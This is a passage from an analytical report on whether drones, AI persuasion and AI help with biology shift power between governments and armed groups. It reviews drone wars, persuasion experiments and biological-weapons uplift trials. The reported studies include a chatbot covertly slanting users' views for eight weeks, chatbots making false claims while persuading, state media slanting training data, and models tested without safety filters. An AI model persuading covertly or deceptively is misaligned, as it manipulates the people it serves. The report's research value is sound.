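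In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (October 2026), Nate Allen of the Africa Center, a US Defense Department research institution, instead judged that easier access to drones had given non-state groups an advantage and that governments would need several layers of defence. According to the allAfrica article on Africa's drone wars, governments have the advantage now, but it will probably narrow. Much of this disagreement arises because the sources discuss different types of drone. The SWP brief covers large drones and explicitly leaves open whether small ones help the weak. Goxho (2026) also describes cheap systems spreading both to armed groups and to states that previously had none.

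Small drones have probably made isolated army posts in Africa harder to hold, as Allen's judgement implies. It is unclear whether this has decided any war. In late 2025 the most serious threat to Mali's government came from jihadists who ambushed fuel tankers on the roads to the capital, which they could have done with only rifles and motorcycles.

#### The Houthis

No armed group has gained more from drones than Yemen's Houthis, but drones did not win them the capital, Sanaa. They took the city in September 2014 with help from army units loyal to a former president, and built up their long-range drones and missiles afterwards with Iranian designs, parts and training. From November 2023 they attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with both, and most of the big container lines rerouted around Africa. The United States bombed them for seven weeks in the spring of 2025, then accepted a truce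 brokered by Oman, and the Houthis stayed in power.

This is a levelling effect, since a poor movement raised the cost of world trade and outlasted a great power's air campaign. But most of the change was between states, or between states and a group very like a state. The movement also needed a patron, as many rebels with Kalashnikovs did.

### Hiding and finding

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues made the most thorough case against the idea of a drone revolution in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). Two of the five researchers, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, also challenged Horowitz's work on suicide bombing. They begin with the growing danger of flying. Radars and missiles have improved so much since the 1960s that defenders can probably hit any aircraft they can see. Aircraft have no cover and stand out against an empty background, so their best protection is to avoid detection while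 they look for targets. Air defences also risk detection, because a radar gives away its position whenever it searches.

Each side therefore tries to find the other without being found. Doing this well takes jammers, decoys, intelligence, secure communications and crews who know when to switch everything off. A drone supplies none of these by itself. Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones should help whichever side is already better at finding and hiding, and do badly against any competent opponent.

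They tested this against three common claims about drones. If drones favour attackers, they should survive over defended territory or be able to destroy its defences. If they even out power between strong and weak sides, weaker sides should rely on them more, especially when close to defeat. If they can destroy any target from a distance, close combat should disappear. The tests covered three wars that commentators had cited as proof of the drone revolution.

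In 2019–20, Libya's UN-recognised government in Tripoli was fighting the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. Turkey gave the government twelve TB2 drones between May and July 2019, and Haftar's Russian-made air defences practically wiped them out within months. By mid-2020 the government had lost 22 of its 24 drones. It began to do better in the war after November 2019, when Turkey sent anti-aircraft missiles and a powerful system that jammed Haftar's radars. In May 2020 Haftar's crews learned to turn off their radars and aim with optical sensors, and they shot down several more drones, but too late to save his campaign. Foreigners had built, supplied and flown every drone on both sides.

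In Syria, Islamic State and other rebel groups used small drones mostly for scouting and dropping light bombs, with little effect on battles. Russian defences disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020. Turkey's large drones did much more damage around Idlib in early 2020, but Turkish forces were also jamming radars and locating Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. When the Syrians stopped using their phones and sent messages on paper, Turkey's advantage shrank abruptly.

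Azerbaijan and Armenia spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020, when they fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion a year and Armenia $638 million. Azerbaijan flew old Antonov biplanes by remote control as bait and destroyed the Armenian radars that tracked them. Its drones then flew almost unopposed until Armenia fielded better defences late in the war. In the most important battle, at the hill town of Shusha, fog kept the drones out of the fighting. About 400 Azerbaijani special-forces soldiers marched through forests for five days to reach the town and fought in its streets. Armenia, the weaker side, turned to ballistic missiles when it was losing.

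The evidence that drones don't automatically favour attackers is strong, because the same models failed in one war and succeeded in another depending on what they faced. The test of whether drones help weaker sides catch up with stronger ones is less convincing. Calcara and colleagues count foreign help as part of a side's strength, so Turkey's rescue of Tripoli supports their view that drones favour the stronger side. The besieged government might instead have seen it as a case of drones helping the weaker side. If a weak side counts as strong once it acquires drones and the equipment to support them, it is hard to see what would count as a levelling effect.

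They also restricted the study to larger drones of the TB2 type. They discuss hobby drones in Syria, but treat them as having too little range and payload to matter much. They caution that the evidence is not definitive and applies only to the current generation of drones, which was reasonable in 2022.

### Ukraine since 2022

The war in Ukraine has been consistent with what they wrote about large drones. Ukraine's TB2 drones did well in the first weeks, while Russian air defences were disorganised, but did much worse afterwards.

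The argument is out of date on small drones. By 2025 Ukrainian officials credited them with well over half of Russian casualties. The RAND commentary from that year still described artillery as far deadlier, so the exact share is in dispute, but nobody now treats small drones as unimportant. Infantry still have to take and hold ground, but they do it in twos and threes, often on foot, because vehicles near the front seldom last long in daylight.

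The contest between hiding and finding has meanwhile sped up, and countermeasures that would once have taken an air force years now take months. Jammers cut the radio links between pilots and drones, so both armies began to steer some drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Both also send drones to hunt other drones.

Drones helped Ukraine hold the line against a much larger enemy when it was short of shells and soldiers. But Ukraine also had Western money and air defences, a large army and an industry that makes millions of drones a year. Russia adopted the same methods and built its own factories. Calcara and colleagues warned that drones alone would not make up for weaker conventional forces, and Ukraine has never had to rely on drones alone. An insurgent group that copies Ukraine's drones gets only a small part of what made them effective.

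Some of the know-how does spread. Separatists in Mali and armed groups in Colombia have fibre-optic drones, and the UN notes that the jammers now in use in Colombia cannot stop them. Mexican groups have hired former Colombian soldiers to improve how they attach explosives to drones.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from wooden cabins on trucks parked near Russian air bases. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps ten of those. Twelve days later Israeli agents attacked air defences and missile launchers in Iran with drones they had smuggled into the country, while about 200 Israeli aircraft carried out the main assault.

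Both of these attacks required far more than cheap drones, though the New Atlantis essay used them to suggest what small groups could soon do. Ukraine spent a year and a half preparing its operation. Its planners had to know where the bombers would be parked, run a base inside Russia, hire drivers who did not know what they were carrying, and get their own people out before the attack. Israel had spent decades recruiting agents in Iran. Both operations relied on intelligence services that few governments could match, and Israel's drones mattered largely because its air force was on the way.

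One element does carry over to domestic rebels. The drones avoided border defences by taking off inside the country, where such rebels already are. In May 2026 the Colombian authorities found a fibre-optic drone loaded with C4 explosive near Bogotá's international airport and the adjacent military air base, and neutralised it before anyone could use it. A group that wants to hit only one parked aircraft or fuel depot may need much less intelligence than Ukraine did.

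### How much of this is AI

The drones in these records have so far used little AI. People fly nearly all of them by hand, with ordinary autopilot functions that hold the aircraft steady. The UN describes a set of connected drones under one command centre in Colombia as a swarm, but such a system does not in itself require AI. Some drones used by the armies in Ukraine, however, can lock on to a target that a person has chosen and steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, so jamming near the target no longer protects it. Amaya cites a warning about the future from InSight Crime, which investigates organised crime, that such drones set a precedent for criminals in Latin America. The record of drone attacks by armed groups is therefore evidence about a cheap weapon, and only indirectly about AI.

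More autonomy would matter most to groups that are short of trained pilots. Suppose a group has five pilots who each launch four exploding drones a day, and one in five drones hits its target, for four hits a day. If guidance software raises the hit rate to three in five, the same pilots make twelve hits. If the software also lets any of fifty fighters launch drones after an afternoon's practice, the group could in principle make 120 hits a day, with each fighter launching four.

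A group launching 200 armed drones a day would need 200 new drones and 200 warheads every day. At $500 a drone, that would cost $100,000 a day before explosives, which most governments could pay but very few insurgencies could. Once the supply of pilots no longer limits attacks, the advantage moves to whoever has a factory or a patron. This would matter less to a group that wants only a handful of attacks a month, because it could use the improvement to make its attacks more accurate rather than more numerous, which suits assassination and sabotage better than conquest.

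Guidance software, unlike warheads, can be copied for free. If a good version leaked from one of the armies that now use it, groups everywhere could have it within weeks, provided it ran on parts they could buy. Autonomous drones also don't need the radio signal that jammers block and police can trace to the pilot, so governments would have to shoot them down instead, at every place worth attacking. Mexico's defence secretary said in 2026 that the army had put 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border, but NCITE found that most of the drone attacks were in central Mexico, although they have been spreading towards the border.

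Most groups would still need people to find the target. A drone can recognise a police truck, but somebody has to know which road the truck will take and when. Informants have always been one of the state's better defences, but autonomy would mean that fewer people have to know about a plot, and so fewer might inform on it.

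## Experiments on AI and political persuasion

Autonomous weapons might let an armed group operate with fewer people, but it would still have to persuade some people to join, give money or keep its secrets. Governments also need people to pay taxes and follow orders. Researchers can study AI persuasion by having people talk to an AI model and measuring how their opinions change, so they don't have to rely on comparisons with printing presses and phones.

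### The main experiments

In a typical study, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot, and then rate the statement again. Each participant is randomly assigned a chatbot that either argues for the statement or chats about something neutral. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, so the difference between their average final ratings is the effect of the persuasion. If the average is 58 in the group that heard the argument and 50 in the other, the effect is 8 points. That could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

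For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points, and conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

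Opinions of famous politicians are harder to move. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans and had a chatbot argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Science in Poland puts this at roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising. About a third of the shift remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The team repeated the experiment with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, and the shifts averaged around ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The American shifts may have been smaller because most Americans had made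 up their minds about Trump years earlier.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI with street canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes.

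| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

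Five to ten months later, a quarter-hour conversation with the AI still had a small effect among people who returned, 1.9 points, down from 12.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Model size, training and accuracy

The 2025 experiments suggest that larger models are more persuasive, with ten times as much computing in training adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. The advantage therefore doesn't necessarily go to whoever can afford the largest models.

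A small model can also be made as persuasive as a larger one. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model that can run on a good laptop, moved opinion by about 6 points on its own. Hackenburg and colleagues then added a second model that scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect to about 9 points, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

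This is evidence of a levelling effect, although the second model was also a version of GPT-4o, and the team had trained it on 56,283 conversations. Paying participants £12 an hour for that many nine-minute conversations would alone cost about £100,000. Many insurgent groups could afford that, and the team has published its code and replication materials. But a jihadist group would still need training conversations with people like those it hopes to recruit, and these would be hard to collect in the Sahel, where few villagers take online surveys.

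Tailoring arguments to the listener, which many people had feared most, added only about 0.4 points. Facts, or claims that sounded factual, worked better. A model told to supply evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could.

Many of the chatbots' claims were wrong. Across the 2025 experiments, 81 percent were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's share fell from 78 to 62 percent when researchers told it to pack its arguments with information. In Lin and Rand's elections study, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than the others in all three countries, even though researchers had told them to stick to facts.

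The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told one large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt lied to. Lying therefore does little to help a propagandist persuade people, but it also carries little risk, at least until somebody checks the claims.

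### From a changed answer to a weakened state

All of these participants had agreed to argue with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use AI for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

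The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If those opinions were counted as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. Even then, 40 percent never saw it mentioned. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up did not change their minds more, so brief asides also seem to be weak persuasion. Users rated the slanted chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

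The field experiment is better evidence about everyday influence than the survey experiments, although it covers one American issue and a deliberately restrained chatbot. The persuader also controlled a service that people were already using every week, an advantage few rebels have. A militia has to draw strangers into a conversation first, probably through a messaging app. Most people also don't go to chatbots for politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count that elections or voting made up about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its Claude models in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms.

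People also hear from the other side, which may warn them that a chatbot is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of telling people beforehand that a chatbot correcting their misconceptions was biased against their party. The stronger warning cut the chatbot's effect by 28 percent, which helps a defender but leaves most of the effect in place.

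Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not.

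This second finding is more worrying for governments, because a rebel movement doesn't need to convert a country if it can get existing sympathisers to act. Signing a petition is safe and takes a minute, though, and AI's effect on even such small acts may not last. In the 2026 contest with human canvassers, AI raised far more money for a children's charity on the day, but its effect on a new donation had vanished about four and a half months later.

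The effect of AI persuasion depends on whether a movement needs votes or fighters. As a rough calculation, suppose rebels get 2 percent of a country's ten million adults into a full conversation. If 21 percent of those 200,000 people change sides, as in the basic-income test, the rebels gain 42,000 supporters. If 14 percent of the effect lasts most of a year, as in the contest with the debaters, about 5,900 remain. That is 0.06 percent of the adults, enough to swing only a very close election, but they would make a serious insurgency if they all became fighters.

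Hardly any of them would become fighters. If one in a hundred did, that would be 59 people, and the movement would still have to find them, check that they weren't informers, and arm, feed and command them. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot can create the trust that Biddle thinks such groups depend on.

### AI in elections and extremist recruitment

Campaigns have adopted AI faster than researchers have measured its effects. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes fabricated clips of candidates as everywhere in the midterm campaigns. One, from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, shows a computer-altered version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, repeating inflammatory remarks about white men. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that Talarico never filmed the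 video.

None of these reports shows that such an advertisement changed an election result. Andrew Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake attack on Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 race for mayor of New York, and Mamdani won. In the Philippines, Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* found that AI fakes were becoming more common before the midterm elections but simpler manipulations were still more widespread. The R Street Institute judged that AI affected the 2024 American election far less than people had feared. These are also mostly one-way messages, which the experiments found less persuasive than conversation.

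An attack on the vote count comes closer to destabilization than a lost election does, because people who think an election was stolen may refuse to obey the winner. According to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), Utah's lieutenant governor had to warn voters about an AI-generated image of fake results posted before the polls closed, which officials caught in time.

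Governments and their critics both use AI images. The American Prospect (2026) reports that in January 2026 a White House account posted a photograph of a protester in Minnesota, altered to darken her skin and show her in tears. Opponents of the immigration agency ICE shared AI images presented as the faces of masked officers. Because the software invents the hidden features, such an image could direct anger at an innocent stranger.

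The evidence on extremist groups consists of examples. Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremist material, had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items by late 2023. After Islamic State attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, its supporters circulated news bulletins with an AI-generated presenter. These cases show that the groups can produce polished propaganda cheaply, but not that anybody joined because of it. Islamic State attracted more than 30,000 foreigners to Syria and Iraq before any of these tools existed. Arrivals all but stopped when it lost its territory and Turkey tightened the border, although the propaganda continued.

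A British case fits the petition experiments better. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen, had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that encouraged him. He had already applied for jobs that would bring him close to the royal family, so the chatbot seems to have strengthened an existing plan. Conversations with AI can also weaken beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

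### Governments and the answers people get

A government can influence chatbots it doesn't own, because models learn from text the government publishes. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents about political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

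To test whether this matters, the researchers gave an open-weight model extra training on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Commercial models showed a similar slant. In 75 percent of comparisons, human raters found the answer to a question in Chinese more favourable than the answer to the same question in English, without knowing which was which. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

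The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and the tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at higher rates. The extra-training experiment is the best evidence of causation, but it used a concentrated set of documents, whereas 6,400 documents would make up about one in 30,000 of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

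With AI, a rebel group could write 6,400 articles in a day, but a state with newspapers and broadcasters has been publishing millions for years. The state's advantage may be greatest in small languages. State media make up as much as 17.8 percent of Uyghur web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Governments often face their most serious revolts among minorities with their own languages, and AI models may give those minorities the answers closest to the government's position.

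Governments can also order companies to restrict what their models say. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese rules require this for politically sensitive content. People elsewhere who download Chinese open-weight models may get the same restrictions, though someone with technical skill can remove some of them by retraining the model.

These studies did not measure whether the slanted answers changed readers' views. Judging by the basic-income experiment, each answer probably has a tiny effect. But a state can keep the slant in place for decades, and most users would have no reason to notice it.

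### When every side has a chatbot

AI gives challengers fluent writers in almost any language for very little money, and they gain most where they previously had none. A ministry of information already employed writers. This is a real levelling effect in the quality of arguments. Reach is another matter. If the audience does not change much and effects simply add up, the net movement of opinion towards the challenger is roughly

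$$r_C e_C-r_G e_G,$$

where r is the share of people that the challenger (C) or the government (G) gets into a conversation and e is the average effect on each of them. Suppose each conversation moves opinion by 10 points. If the government reaches 30 percent of people through an official app and the rebels reach 2 percent, the average moves 2.8 points towards the government. Tripling the rebels' effect would reduce that only to 2.4.

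The calculation assumes that people find both sides equally believable, but a government that has just let the currency collapse can't count on being believed as readily as its opponents. It also leaves out the firms that own the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had equal access, power could go to these firms, which decide what positions a model will argue for. Such a company is already a strong actor, and so is a government that can compel it.

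On balance, the persuasion evidence favours incumbents where they control platforms and still have some credibility. But the participants in these experiments lived in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, none of which is close to civil war. In a country where people no longer listen to the state, cheap persuasion could well favour whoever they still trust.

The experiments don't test what happens after years in which every side uses such tools on everyone. The messages might cancel out. People might also stop believing any of them, which would probably hurt governments more than rebels, because a state needs people to accept election results and tax bills, while rebels may only need people not to accept them. These slow effects will be hard to measure because AI, unlike 3G, reached most regions at nearly the same time, leaving few places to compare.

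## Trials of whether AI helps novices towards biological weapons

Drones and propaganda usually weaken a government slowly, but a biological weapon might let a handful of people do more harm in a few months than an insurgency does in years. That makes it the extreme case of a levelling technology. Researchers can't ask people to build one, so they run uplift trials, in which some participants get an AI model, others get only the ordinary internet, and both groups attempt the same safe task. Uplift is how much better the group with AI does. Because people use "uplift" in several senses, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison each time.

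The trials so far differ on all of these, which is much of the reason their results seem to conflict. In some, participants write a plan that experts grade. In others they answer exam questions, and in a few they work in a laboratory.

### Written plans and exam questions

In a 2023 classroom exercise, students without scientific training got chatbots to give them potentially dangerous information about biology. The exercise had no comparison group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. RAND then randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model from the summer of 2023. Experts found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans (p = 0.64), but with so few teams, RAND could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

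OpenAI ran a bigger trial in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. The models in these early trials are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about present risk.

By 2025, AI models were beating specialists on difficult questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the experts' score on the questions without images at 21.1 percent.

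The experts' score looks very low partly because of the test's format. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer must select all the true ones and no others. If each question had five statements, a person who judged each statement correctly 73 percent of the time would get about 21 percent of the questions right, while a person who did so 85 percent of the time would get 44 percent. A moderate advantage on each statement therefore becomes a much larger one in the final score.

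Novices can gain much of this ability by using AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds on longer computer tasks. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those without (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, presumably because they overruled some correct answers or failed to ask for them.

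### In the laboratory

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees without laboratory experience a multi-day task. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) calls the pilot one of the rare public attempts to measure skill separately from knowledge. The employees who had AI did somewhat better than those who didn't, but ten people are too few to rule out chance.

The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on basic tasks that together stand in for the steps of making a virus. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials but no instructions. Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to have access to the internet only and 77 to also have access to the leading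 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters, including 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), before the results came out. Most had expected a quite different outcome.

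| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering people or substantially helping them, though probably not with a fivefold gain. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these are far from 21 independent results because an early lead carries over to later steps.

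The gap between AI models' exam scores and how much they help novices in the lab has several plausible causes. Experts write the exam questions and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice may not know which facts matter or notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn from a demonstration, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

An experiment also takes many correct decisions in a row. If a project needs ten and an adviser gets each one right 90 percent of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is only 35 percent. If the adviser is right 99 percent of the time, the chance rises to 90 percent. Participants could retry, so their actual chances were better than this, but the calculation suggests that a model could improve steadily for years with little visible effect in the laboratory and then quite suddenly make a large difference.

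In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice had caused many of the failures. They reread the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which began with a design step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having passed that step, but only 29 of them had used a design that could have worked. Twelve of the 56 went on to succeed, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent that had made hands-on skill look like the obstacle.

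People who chose a good design probably also did the hands-on work more carefully, so 41 percent may be too high for the other participants. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the 2025 trial should give little reassurance about those models. Open-weight models lag the leading models by a few months, and they have had more than a year to catch up with the ones the trial tested.

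### The results of 2026

The largest trial of written plans came from Amazon in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with a little relevant education, 139 of them for biology. Some planned with a search engine, some with an unreleased AI model, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts graded each plan without knowing which tools its author had used. They rated 19 percent of the AI-assisted biology plans as containing expert-level instruction, but Amazon found no material uplift in biology. It found material uplift for radiological weapons, and reports that the effect fell below its threshold after safeguards were added.

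An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. A smaller benefit could therefore have been missed. Graders also had to guess whether the plans might work, because nobody would ever carry them out.

AI has helped more in trials with trained scientists. Anthropic tested two groups of biologists with doctorates, one with access to its Claude Mythos Preview model and the other with only the internet. On a scale from zero to one, the first group's plans averaged 0.64 and the second's 0.37, a statistically significant difference, although graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also describes OpenAI's July model as meaningfully helpful to experts, though it still needed a person's judgement.

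Companies have mixed motives in such assessments, since a finding of danger delays a product but also advertises its power. But the reported misuse fits the pattern. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) summarises five worrying cases that Anthropic found among Claude's users, all involving scientists. Some of the scientists belonged to state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Anthropic can't see what people do with open-weight models, so five cases are weak evidence of the total.

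If AI helps experts most, much of the early benefit goes to governments, which employ many of them. A small state with a few dozen biologists might be able to run a secret weapons programme that once needed hundreds, which would alter power between states more than within them. No published trial seems to have tested how much AI helps experts with laboratory work.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the practical barrier

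The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of how hard it is to make and use biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, a lot of money and several trained scientists. It tried repeatedly to spread disease around Tokyo and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody that way. Its chemical weapons worked, though much less well than it had hoped. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

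The programme struggled partly because of how the sect was organized. The leader could order and fund it, but the hierarchy was so rigid that few people could tell him it was failing. Secrecy also kept the sect from consulting outside specialists. An AI model could have replaced some of those specialists without risk of betrayal, but it would have done much less to make the leader aware of the programme's failures.

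The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and the American one, which President Nixon ended in 1969, employed thousands. A terrorist would need fewer people, because both governments wanted enough reliable weapons to fight a war. The FBI concluded that a single scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he had decades of training and worked in an American army laboratory.

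Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that security specialists rely too heavily on inexperience as a defence. By tacit knowledge they mean skill that is hard to write down, including expert judgement that nobody has recorded, manual skill, and knowledge that exists only in a team that has learned to work together. They think novices can learn routine laboratory work in weeks, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

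If so many people have the basic skills and almost none has attempted an attack, lack of skill cannot be the main thing preventing one. Most biologists don't want to kill anybody, and the few who might would also need money, materials and secrecy. AI matters because it could give the skills to people who already want to carry out an attack. Nobody knows how many such people there are, and no trial can measure it.

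AI agents may help novices with the harder parts of making biological weapons. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including the messy results that earlier tests tended to leave out. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* found that agents were increasingly able to do parts of laboratory work but were inconsistent at applying the output of their design tools.

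Automated laboratories could also replace hands-on skill. Some companies already let customers send instructions over the internet for robots to carry out. Customers then need the company's permission instead of laboratory skill, because the company can check who they are, refuse orders and keep records. A group could avoid those checks only by owning the robots, which currently requires a lot of money and someone who can maintain them.

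### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered what would follow if the barriers disappeared. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" can be set out in four steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, at some point a small group will be able to devastate civilization cheaply. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
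2. People's motives vary so widely that somebody would do it, even if nearly everyone else were appalled.
3. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every such group, and they can't be relied on to act together.
4. Devastation is therefore almost certain unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

The third step is demanding because even a small failure rate matters when many groups try. If 100 capable groups tried each year and police had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through in a given year would be 63 percent. Reducing that to 1 percent would require a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each group. Ordinary detective work is far less reliable than that, so the argument leads to monitoring everyone.

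Bostrom offers this as a hypothesis. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that showing it to be true was not his paper's main purpose. The argument also concerns what survival would require. It becomes a forecast only if we also assume that no government could tolerate the danger, and that those able to build the necessary surveillance would do so.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he also stresses the dangers of relying too heavily on strong governance. A government that can stop any small group from making a weapon can also stop small groups from organising against it. If such a government turned murderous, nobody could remove it.

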